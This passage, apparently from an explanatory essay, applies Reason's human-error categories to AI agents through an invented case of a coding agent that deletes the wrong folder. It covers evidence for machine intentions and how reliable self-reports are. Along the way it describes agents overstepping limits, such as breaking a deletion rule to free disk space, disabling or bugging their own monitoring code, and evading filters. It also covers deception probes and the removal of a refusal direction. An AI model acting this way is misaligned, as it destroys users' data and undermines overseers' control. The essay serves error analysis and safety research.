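# Classifying AI agent errors when intentions cannot be observed: stated reasoning and hindsight bias

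## What are slips, lapses and mistakes, and why does telling them apart require the intention?

Slips, lapses and mistakes are the three basic kinds of human error in a classification by the psychologist James Reason. Someone who means to press one button but presses the one next to it has made a slip. Someone who means to post a letter but forgets has had a lapse. Someone who does exactly what they meant to do, but whose plan was wrong, has made a mistake. Safety specialists in medicine and heavy industry use these categories because each kind of error tends to have its own causes and remedies.

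When an AI agent that writes code or books travel deletes the wrong files, the people running it want to know what sort of error it made so that they can prevent the next one. Reason's categories, which seem suited to this, require knowing what the agent intended. Investigators usually have only a log of its actions and some text it wrote along the way.

### An agent and its log

An agent is a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text) that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, which are other programs that read files, run commands or search the web, and uses the results to choose its next step.

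In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and then clear /tmp/build, a folder of temporary files. The agent has a standing instruction to delete nothing outside /tmp without asking. It spends forty steps on the test, during which it opens a settings file that lists /build, a different folder at the top level of the disk, as the place for the project's output. One command also returns a warning that the disk is nearly full. The agent then writes "Now I'll clear the build directory", runs a command that deletes /build, gets no error message, and reports that the build directory is clear. The temporary files are still in /tmp/build, and the deleted folder held the only copy of the team's past releases.

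The full record of such a run is a trajectory: the instructions, the written reasoning, the actions and the tool results. The sentence about clearing the build directory belongs to the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, an agent can announce that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. According to the guide, an agent's behaviour also varies from one run to the next, so a single log records only one of the things the agent might have done.

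An investigator of the /build case therefore knows what the developer asked for, what the agent did and what state the disk is in, but not what the agent intended. The instruction comes closest to showing this, but it records what the developer wanted.

### Reason's three questions

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors with three questions, which he asks in order:

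1. Was there a prior intention to act? If there was none, the event was an involuntary action, and Reason does not count it as an error at all.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If they did not, the person made a slip or had a lapse. In a slip the execution fails. In a lapse the person loses the intention from memory before the moment to act on it.
3. Did the actions achieve their desired outcome? If the person did what they planned and still missed the goal, the error is probably a mistake, and the fault lies in the planning.

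The second question compares the action with the actor's own plan, and the third compares the result with the actor's own goal. A log records only the action and the result, so the plan and the goal have to come from another source. Deleting /build went against the developer's wishes whatever the agent was trying to do, so we can't use that fact to determine which kind of error it was.

Reason illustrates the types with four medical cases. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has a lapse. The other two cases are mistakes in treating patients with kidney disease, who need adjusted doses of certain drugs. One physician uses the wrong formula to adjust the dose of an antibiotic, and a junior doctor does not adjust the dose because he or she does not know that the disease requires it.

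These labels seem obvious only because Reason tells the reader what each person was thinking. The pharmacist who receives the first prescription sees "5 mg". This was a slip if the physician meant 0.5 and a mistake if the physician believed 5 was the right dose, but the prescription looks the same either way. The nurse with the late dose may have forgotten it or decided that another patient came first. Researchers who classify real cases have the same difficulty. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, a study that applied Reason's types to prescriptions, reports that some errors fitted more than one type.

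### Skills, rules, knowledge and violations

Reason distinguishes the two kidney cases using levels of performance that he took from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen describes three levels at which people perform a task. At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and then acts without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule-based level, a person in a familiar situation follows a stored rule or procedure. At the knowledge-based level, no rule fits, so the person has to state the goal explicitly, work out a plan and test it mentally or by trial and error.

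Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes occur at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. The physician with the wrong formula followed a bad procedure, which is a rule-based mistake. The junior doctor, who lacked a piece of knowledge, made a knowledge-based mistake. A good rule can also cause harm when someone applies it in the wrong situation. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of an operator who knew that a tank took about 30 minutes to fill. Someone had fitted a wider pipe without telling him. When the high-level alarms sounded, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full so soon, and it overflowed. An alarm log would show the same thing, an alarm and no response, if he had fallen asleep.

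Rasmussen concedes that the line between skill and rule is "not quite distinct", because it shifts with training and attention. He adds that people can usually report the rules they follow but cannot describe how they control a skilled action.

A violation differs from slips, lapses and mistakes because it is a deliberate departure from a rule that the actor knows. HSE stresses that most violations are well-meant attempts to get the job done, and that sabotage is rare. In one of its examples, a steel erector fell 20 metres to his death. His employer had supplied harnesses, but the structure had nothing to fix them to. Reason's three questions do not identify violations, because a worker who breaks a rule on purpose may have acted as planned and got the desired result. The investigator also needs to ask whether the worker knew the rule and meant to break it.

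The same conduct can be a mistake or a violation, depending on what the person knew and intended. Before the rail crash at Clapham in London, a technician rewiring a signal box had a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. Reason gives this as an example of applying a bad rule, which is a rule-based mistake. HSE cites the inquiry into the same crash, which found that maintenance staff had routinely stopped using the prescribed method for certain tasks, and classes this as a routine violation. Both descriptions are reasonable. Which one fits the technician depends on whether he knew the prescribed method and set it aside or had simply learned the job that way, and nobody can tell that from the wires. HSE warns in its shorter web guidance that people often misclassify mistakes caused by poor training as violations.

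### Where the categories came from

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defined a slip as an action that was not what the person intended, before Reason's best-known book appeared. Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist, studied roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection. In one of his examples, a driver means to stop at the fish store, a short way off the usual route home, but habit takes over at the turning and the driver arrives home without any fish. The drive was an error only because the driver had meant to stop at the store, so an onlooker who didn't know that would have seen only a competent drive home.

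Norman could say where his drivers had meant to go because he had asked them or had a note of it. For his own collection, he used slips that the person or an observer had written down immediately afterwards, and he tried to record what the person had been thinking. His categories therefore rest on people's own accounts of their intentions, more than readers may realize if they see only the list of categories.

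Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, place Norman's paper and a 1982 book by Reason and Mycielska at the start of a wave of research that followed the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, though they doubt that "human error" is a well-defined category. According to *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), a blog post on the history of these models, Rasmussen came to the subject from engineering, after designing a control room for a Danish reactor and studying how technicians find faults in electronic circuits. Reason built his own model on Rasmussen's levels. His 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error* quotes for medical staff, covers every occasion when a planned sequence of activities fails to achieve its intended outcome, unless the failure was due to chance. Because the definition refers to a plan and an intended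 outcome, we need the intention to identify an error, even before we classify it.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the intention is known. Norman describes an early text editor with one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. A user who typed "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. The user had typed what they meant to type, so by Reason's second question the action went as planned, which points towards a mistake. Norman calls it a slip, because the user had misread the situation. Similarly, Reason's list of slips and lapses includes a train driver who sees a red signal as green. An agent that deletes a folder in the belief that it is working on a disposable copy of the disk would be hard to classify for the same reason.

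### Classifying without the intention

Reason names four elements of an error that a classification can use: the intention, the action, the outcome and the context. He says that different schemes serve different purposes, and that he favoured intention at first because, as a cognitive psychologist, he was studying the mental processes behind error.

Sorting by outcome ranks errors by severity, from harmless "free lessons" up to accidents. An organisation can see from this how much harm an error did, but rather little about how it arose, because the damage depends largely on circumstances. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same kind of slip at the controls of a reactor can help cause a disaster. If the developer had kept a backup of /build, the deletion would have been a free lesson, even though the agent would have done nothing differently.

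A scheme based on context groups errors by the situations that provoke them, such as interruptions. People who return to a task after an interruption may think they had got further than they had, and skip a step. Grouping errors this way helps prevent them, because working conditions are easier to change than how people think. The forty steps between the instruction and the deletion are part of the context, but they show only that the agent could have forgotten the instruction.

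Sorting errors by action appeals most to people working from a log, because the log records actions. The usual labels are omission, commission (doing something one should not have done) and substitution. Norman objected that such labels do not help explain the underlying mechanisms and soon multiply into unwieldy lists. Reason uses omission to show why. To carry out a necessary step, a person has to include it in the plan, keep the intention in memory until the right moment, execute it, and check that it happened. A step can be omitted because of a failure at any of these stages.

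The /build log contains an omission of this kind: the agent never checked the path before deleting. It may never have planned to check, which would make the omission part of a mistake. It may have planned a check but lost the intention during the forty steps, which would be a lapse, or dropped the check at the moment of acting, which would be a slip. In each case, a later review of its own progress could have caught the omission but did not. The log shows the same missing check in all three cases. Norman notes that omissions are hard to notice because when a person forgets both the act and the intention, little remains to alert anyone.

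Much of the current work on agent failures nevertheless starts from the record. *AgentRx* (2026) has a language model grade failed steps by answering yes-or-no questions, many of which it can check directly, such as whether the tool reported a syntax error or the connection timed out. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies 1,196 failure episodes from the code-sharing site GitHub by who or what was responsible, the type of failure, the stage of work and the capability involved. Norman's complaint about unwieldy lists partly applies here too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found more than sixty named error categories in 27 papers on agents and had to merge them into six clusters.

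These schemes suit an engineer who needs to know which component to inspect, and two graders are more likely to agree about a syntax error than about a purpose. They are little help with the deletion of /build, where the command was well formed and the tool worked correctly. They also tend to depend on intention after all. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by where they appear in the trajectory, under reasoning, control flow or action. Reasoning covers failures in the agent's internal decision-making, and action covers failures in executing its decisions. A grader has to know what the agent had decided to delete before placing the deletion of /build under one or the other.

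### One log, five errors

HSE's list of typical slips includes doing the right thing "on the wrong object", and a reader of the /build log will probably think of that description first. It may be correct, but the table also lists four other accounts that each fit every line of the log.

| Type of error | What the agent meant to do | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Delete /tmp/build | It left out "/tmp" when it wrote the command | A deletion tool that shows the full path and its contents and asks for confirmation |
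| Lapse | At the start, delete /tmp/build | After forty steps it had lost the exact path and kept only "clear the build directory" | Repeat the original instruction to the agent just before the deletion |
| Rule-based mistake | Delete /build, because the settings file names it as the output folder | It applied a rule that works in most projects, although the developer had named another folder | Correct the rule, so that a path in the request overrides the settings file |
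| Knowledge-based mistake | Delete /build, in the belief that /build and /tmp/build were two names for one folder | It reasoned from a false picture of an unfamiliar machine | Describe the machine's layout, or make the agent look up where a path leads |
| Violation | Delete /build to free space on a full disk, knowing that the rule forbade it | It put finishing the job above the rule | Take away its permission to delete there, and give it a quick way to ask for space |

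In the log, the settings file seems to point to a rule-based mistake, the disk warning to a violation, and the long gap to a lapse. But all of these cues were present at once, and any of them may not have influenced the agent. The agent's own sentence doesn't settle the question either, since "the build directory" could mean either folder.

The repairs follow HSE's advice for people fairly closely. HSE says that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which even the most experienced workers make, and recommends better-designed equipment and tasks. For lapses, it also suggests reminders, such as a half-completed checklist left in plain view. For mistakes, its main remedy is training on good procedures. For violations, it advises managers to improve detection, drop unnecessary rules, explain the reasons for the rest and relieve the pressures that make people break them. HSE also accepts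 that some errors don't fit a single category and may need several measures.

A block on deleting anything outside /tmp would have saved the files under all five accounts, and an operator in a hurry should install it before classifying the error. But the block doesn't remove the cause of the deletion. An agent that trusts settings files over the developer's words will still do so inside /tmp, where the block has no effect. An agent that broke the rule to finish the job may look for another way to free the space. If the deletion was a slip, explaining why the rule matters won't help, because the agent never decided to break it.

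To choose the right repair, an operator therefore has to fill in the second column of the table. It is disputed whether language models have intentions, but choosing among the five rows requires an intention or something that serves the same role, and it can't be determined from the actions in the log.

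## What could count as an intention in a language-model agent?

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models like people, finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), however, concludes that, on a wide range of philosophical accounts, language agents can have beliefs and desires.

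An operator can find out what went wrong with /build without settling this, but needs something to use as the agent's plan and goal to answer Reason's three questions. At least five things could serve as these, and they can lead to different labels.

### The plan the agent wrote down

The easiest candidate to find is the plan in the agent's chain of thought. It is worth taking seriously because, according to *AI Wellbeing*, designers build language agents so that their written beliefs and plans work roughly as everyday psychology says beliefs and desires do. If an agent notes "delete /tmp/build" and rereads its notes before each step, the note does much of what an intention does for a person.

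Reason's questions are easy to answer when an agent has clearly written what it intends to do. An agent that wrote "/tmp/build" and deleted /build made a slip or had a lapse, while one that wrote "/build" and deleted /build made a mistake. The agent in the example wrote only "the build directory", which fits either. An agent may also act without writing anything first. By Reason's first question, its action would then be involuntary and not an error, a classification that doesn't help someone who has lost their files. Written reasoning also may not reflect what caused the action.

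*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats an older definition of intention from AI research, Cohen and Levesque's (1990) "choice with commitment", which requires more than a sentence. An agent with an intention in this sense looks for a way to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and tracks whether its attempts succeed. The agent in the example never looked at /tmp/build after the deletion, so it was at best weakly committed to emptying that folder. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) doubts that chatbots commit to specific outcomes at all, because their training teaches them to make choices that score well. If that is right, it is hard to see how an agent could have a lapse, which is the loss of a commitment.

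### A factor that predicts what the agent does

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts a practical version of this idea, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that belief. Programmers already use this approach when they guess that a model "thinks" they are using a different software tool and get better results by correcting it in the prompt.

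On this view, an investigator would look at what the agent does in many situations. If it clears whichever folder the settings file names, across many projects, then it probably meant to clear /build, and the deletion was a mistake. If it deletes /tmp/build in 99 runs out of 100, then it was probably aiming at /tmp/build, and the one deletion of /build was a slip. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides models' errors into a systematic part and an incoherent part that furthers no goal.

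Inferring intentions from how well they predict behaviour works less well for slips that happen regularly. In Norman's example, a driver means to stop at the fish store but drives home out of habit. An observer who had watched a hundred of these drives would predict the journey home very accurately and might conclude that the driver intended it. To recognise the slip, the observer would need other evidence, such as seeing the driver turn back on noticing that there was no fish. Likewise, an agent that often drops "/tmp" from its commands would seem to intend to delete /build, unless someone also tested how it reacts when it finds /tmp/build still full.

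Smith and colleagues explain why language models are harder to interpret than animals. We can be fairly certain of an animal's goals (food, safety, mating), so we can work out its beliefs from its actions. With a model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. Its beliefs also shift with the context, and it readily role-plays when given a description of a situation. A simple reflex can also look like a plan. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be tricking its owner, or may merely have learned that whining gets the door opened.

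Even a good prediction may leave the content of an intention vague. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home and may believe only that it is there, not that it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The agent may similarly have intended to clear "the build directory" without having either path in mind. If so, no further evidence would show which of the two it meant.

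### What the agent would do if the outcome were already secured

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in terms of cause and effect. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them, so she intends them to grow.

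Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose that growth is worth 5 to Alice, that watering costs her 1, and that it also wets the floor, which she doesn't care about. Watering is then worth 4. Doing nothing is worth 0, but doing nothing with growth guaranteed is worth 5, so growth was an intended outcome. Doing nothing with a wet floor guaranteed is still worth 0, so the wet floor was a side effect. In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and could have followed another policy π′. The agent intends the set of outcomes Y if

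expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it,

and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. The set matters because people can act for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help others, to look good and to save tax, and would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. All three are intended, but the charity's newsletter, which arrives as a result, is not.

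A model's utilities are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition, which tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice, however its environment changes, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. In one demonstration, a user reports a heart attack and asks GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Its advice changed once help was assured, so by the definition it had intended the user to get help.

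In the /build case, an investigator can use the definition to decide what to vary. If the agent would have left /build alone on a disk with plenty of room, it deleted the folder to free space. If /build had been empty from the start, a deletion command would point to a slip, because an agent that meant to clear /tmp/build would still have run one. No deletion would point to a mistake, because an agent that meant to clear /build would have had nothing to do.

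Such a test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text on making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Similarly, telling the agent that /build is already empty might alert it that /build and /tmp/build are different folders, removing the false belief that the investigator wanted to test.

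The definition fits some of Reason's categories better than others. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future, and the definition covers only the first. It therefore does not cover what is lost in a lapse, which is an intention for the future. It also leaves out harm that the agent foresees but does not want. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. An agent that deleted /build to free space, knowing that a rule forbade it, likewise intended to free the space but not to break the rule. To call this a violation, we have to ask what the agent knew as well as what it intended.

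### A representation inside the model

Smith and colleagues argue that a system can have a belief without an internal structure that expresses it, though such a structure may be enough for a belief. They reject as too strict the view of some philosophers that the structure is required. An internal representation would still answer Reason's second question directly. If the model's internal activity represented "/tmp/build" and drove the deletion, but the command came out as "/build", the agent made a slip.

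Researchers look for such representations with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes on harmless text in which models gave sarcastic answers, played a game of "wrong answers only", and recited or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive, apparently because it superficially resembled deception. Similarly, a probe that finds "/tmp/build" inside the agent might detect only that the words appear in the developer's request.

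To show that a representation drives an action, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the action changes. In an experiment that Gupta and colleagues cite as a good example, researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, while its general abilities stayed nearly the same.

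### The developer's intention

We could also ignore what the agent intended and compare its action with what the developer wanted. This requires no theory of machine minds, and two graders with the same instructions will usually agree. But the answer to Reason's second question is then "no" for the deletion of /build under all five accounts in the earlier table, because none of them matches the developer's plan. We would have to call every error a "slip", including a deliberate violation. "Departure from instructions" would be a clearer label. It is useful for counting failures, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a better deletion tool and stricter permissions.

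### Five definitions of one deletion

Suppose that investigators of the /build case made all the findings in this table.

| What counts as the intention | Invented finding | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The written plan | At step 3 the agent wrote "afterwards, delete /tmp/build", but at step 40 it wrote only "the build directory" | Lapse |
| A factor that predicts behaviour | In most projects the agent deletes large folders when the disk is nearly full, even where it can recite a rule against this | Violation |
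| The outcome that made the difference | In this case it still deletes /build when the disk has room, but deletes nothing when /build is already empty | Mistake |
| An internal representation | Its internal activity treats the two paths as one folder, and it spares /build when researchers change this | Knowledge-based mistake |
| The developer's intention | The developer asked for /tmp/build | Departure from instructions |

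These findings can all be true at once, because the agent's usual response to a full disk may not be what caused this deletion, and its notes may not mention its false belief about the folders. Two investigators could therefore agree on every fact, yet one could report a violation and the other a mistake because they mean different things by "intended". Anyone who applies Reason's labels to an agent should state which meaning they are using.

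### Misalignment and mistakes

Much of the work on AI safety uses a different distinction, which depends on what the system knew. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would cause harm that the developer did not intend. For example, an agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line and burns it out because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance.

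Shah and colleagues use "mistake" much more broadly than Reason does, covering both bad plans and good plans carried out badly. Reason would say that the agent that left out "/tmp" made a slip, the one that lost the path over forty steps had a lapse, and the one that mistook the two folders for the same one made a mistake. Shah and colleagues would call all three errors mistakes, because none of the agents realised what it was deleting. They attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, and recommend more capable systems, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, and deployment in stages.

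The agent that knowingly broke the rule to free space is a clear case of misalignment. The agent that trusted the settings file over the developer's words is harder to classify, because Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. They count harm as misalignment if it arises from an "intrinsic reason", a factor in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse, even if the model could not put it into words. One of their examples is a trading system whose training rewards profits and penalises getting caught at insider trading. They class its insider trading as misalignment even if the system comes to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. By the same logic, the agent's rule-based mistake is also misalignment if training taught it to put settings files above the user's request.

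An extrinsic reason lies in the agent's surroundings. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that jokes about death with no way of knowing that the user is at a funeral. If nothing available to the agent showed that /build held the only copy of the past releases, losing them was a mistake in the same sense.

Others use a narrower test, closer to the everyday meaning of "know". *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ask whether a model made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict with its operator and still pursued its own goal.

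The distinction matters because the two cases need different safeguards. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until the user approves them can stop a confused agent that was trying to speed up the system. An agent that meant to escape monitoring would find a way round the filter. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues make the same point in *Why Did My Model Do That?* about a coding agent that puts a bug into its own monitoring code.

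An operator needs both distinctions. Knowing whether the agent understood that it was going against the developer helps the operator decide how far to trust it with other tasks. If the agent did not understand this, Reason's categories help the operator decide what to fix.

### Can one model hold two beliefs?

All of this assumes that there is a single answer to what the agent believed or intended. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports an objection, which it credits largely to Jack Lindsey, that there may be no single answer. A model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and it may hold a belief at one token but not at another. One circuit (a group of connected parts in the network) may also drive an action while another represents it as bad. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) mentions the related worry that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users or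 prompts.

The agent may have registered the rule against deleting outside /tmp when it read its instructions, but not when it wrote the command. People do this too, and in Reason's scheme it is a lapse. The error is harder to classify when two circuits conflict at the same moment. A worker who reluctantly breaks a rule has still weighed it and decided. In a model, the circuit that marks the deletion as forbidden may play no part in the decision, and it's unclear whether the deletion would then count as a violation.

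The post tries to avoid this problem by defining motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. *Model Incrimination*, for instance, attributes the model Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts to a disposition towards less effort. This can be a good description whether the behaviour comes from one circuit or twenty.

### How much evidence does a claim about intention need?

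Gupta and colleagues think many studies of humanlike misbehaviour in AI overstate their findings. Intention is one of their main examples of a concept without an agreed definition. The same behaviour can come from following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit that training rewarded, such as "finish the task", or pursuing a real internal goal. Measurements can also vary with the scoring method. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs with different LLM judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

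They therefore separate behavioural evidence of what a model does and how often, functional evidence of what effects this has, and causal-mechanistic evidence of why it happens. They would treat any claim about intent as unsupported without causal-mechanistic evidence. One objection is that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous when the risks are severe. They reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation. But the operator in the /build case, who has only the log, should not yet write that the agent meant to break the rule.

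Those who see an intention as a useful predictor don't need to find a plan inside the model. *Can AI systems have free will?* goes further and argues that if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, this is at least good evidence that it is one. Researchers can test whether such descriptions are useful. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their choices in decision problems, and found that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of their beliefs, especially in highly capable models.

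The two positions are closer than they seem. Gupta and colleagues also accept a cause that lies in the prompt or the training, and they count behaviour that still predicts the same objective when the incentives change. A predictor would largely meet their standard if it stayed accurate in new situations, including ones designed to make it fail, but not if it only fit the incident.

A well-tested predictor is probably enough for choosing a repair. If two possible intentions lead to the same behaviour in every situation the agent will face, the operator has no practical need to tell them apart. But a predictor describes what an agent tends to do, so it can give only a probable explanation of an error that has already happened. An agent that usually relies on settings files may still have left out "/tmp" by accident on the day it deleted /build.

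## Can people report what they intended, and does the same method work on agents?

After a person makes an error, an investigator can ask what they meant to do, and Reason's classification rests largely on the answers. People are often wrong about why they acted, but they seem much better at reporting what they planned. An agent's chain of thought looks like a running report of what it intends, and researchers have begun to use it to sort agents' errors much as Reason sorted human ones.

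### The diaries behind the taxonomy

Reason collected many of his examples of slips from diaries. *Inducing Slips of Action* (Clark, 2007) describes two of his studies. In the first, 35 volunteers wrote down each occasion when they did something other than what they had intended, noting the intended action, the actual action, the time and the circumstances. They reported 433 incidents in total. In the second, 63 volunteers answered more detailed questions, including some about their state of mind and surroundings.

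The volunteers slipped most often during highly practised activities, and many reported that they had been acting in a "largely automatic way". Reason found four main types of slip:

- repeating an action, such as adding an ingredient twice
- acting on the wrong object, such as trying to brush one's teeth with a comb
- inserting an action that doesn't belong, such as putting vinegar in the wrong recipe
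- leaving an action out, such as forgetting the cream in one's coffee

Apart from the omissions, these slips looked like normal actions that would have been fine in other circumstances, like the drive home in Norman's fish-store example.

Reason relied on diaries because slips are fairly rare and because people pay more attention in a laboratory. *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* repeated his method with 189 volunteers, who reported an average of 6.4 slips in a week. But diaries only include the errors that people notice. This limit also applies to *Detection of Everyday Errors*, which uses a diary collection of nearly 600 slips and mistakes to classify how people discover their own errors.

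Experimenters can avoid relying on self-report by telling people what to intend. Clark taught 30 students a sequence of hand movements and then changed some of the cues. When a student made the practised movement instead of the new one, Clark could call it a slip because she had set the goal. Developers also set goals for their agents, but they seldom specify every step, so the agent has to work out much of the plan itself.

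### Why people misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

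Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. The person then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the hint had helped them. Before giving the real hint, Maier had shown some people a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

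Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in these situations explain themselves much as an onlooker would, by choosing a cause that sounds plausible. They therefore propose a strict test of self-knowledge, which requires a person's account to be more accurate than that of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. An operator could apply the same test to an agent. If another model can produce the agent's explanation of its error from the log alone, that explanation adds no evidence about what the agent intended.

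People can defend choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. In 354 such trials, people noticed the swap immediately only 46 times, or 13%. Later interviews raised the total to no more than 26%. Some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for genuine choices.

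Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect, called choice blindness, with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

These results are a problem for diary studies, because diarists can record a slip only if they notice that the outcome differs from what they intended. It is less clear how many everyday slips people miss this way. A preference between two strangers' faces is probably vaguer than a plan to stop at the fish store, and Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form specific, detailed intentions. Some of their participants also gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding.

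### What people can report more reliably

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that much of the evidence against self-report comes from asking people for information they never had. In their model, people who think aloud report what they are attending to. People who explain themselves later have to retrieve what they were attending to from long-term memory, and they may not bother if a plausible answer comes to mind first. If they never paid attention to the cause, they have nothing to retrieve and can only guess. On this account, the passers-by could not report the effect of position because they had never thought about it.

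Reports made at the time tend to match behaviour much better. Dulany and O'Connell repeated an often-cited card-sorting experiment that had seemed to show that people did not follow the rules they stated. They analysed each trial and found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that thinking aloud revealed more about how people made decisions than later reports did.

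People who think aloud still leave things out. As Rasmussen noted, people cannot describe how they control skilled actions. They also tend to fall silent when a task is difficult. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If a driver says "now the fish store", that is good evidence the driver means to go there, but a driver who says nothing may have the same plan.

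Slips are most common in the practised activities that people find hard to describe. But an investigator only needs to know where the driver meant to go, not how the driver turned the wheel. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own plans better than an observer does. They doubt only that people can observe the processes that produce their behaviour. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to about the evidence needed to answer Reason's second question, whether the actions went as planned.

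In the /build case, "I was going to delete /tmp/build" describes a plan, while "I deleted /build because the settings file named it" gives a cause. An investigator mainly needs the first kind of report to tell a slip from a mistake. Telling a rule-based mistake from a knowledge-based one also requires knowing what produced the plan, which people report less reliably.

An agent's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, because the agent writes it before it acts. If the human findings applied to agents, an operator should trust what the agent wrote just before the deletion more than its later explanation, which may come only from rereading the log, as the investigator's does. However, Ericsson and Simon's argument depends on how human attention and memory work, so only tests on language models can show whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its actions.

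### People and agents playing the same games

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of people thinking aloud with those of agents that wrote out their reasoning. Both played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on coloured grids. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover how the controls work and how to win.

The human data consist of 144 successful runs by 64 paid participants across 25 games, with 136,876 actions. Participants talked into a microphone as they played, and a reminder appeared if they were silent for about ten seconds. Liu and colleagues also collected published agent runs on the same games. They counted errors in 119 successful runs by agents with a harness, which is software around the model that helps it remember, plan or test its ideas. In place of speech, they used the agents' published reasoning,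 code and notes.

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors into three types:

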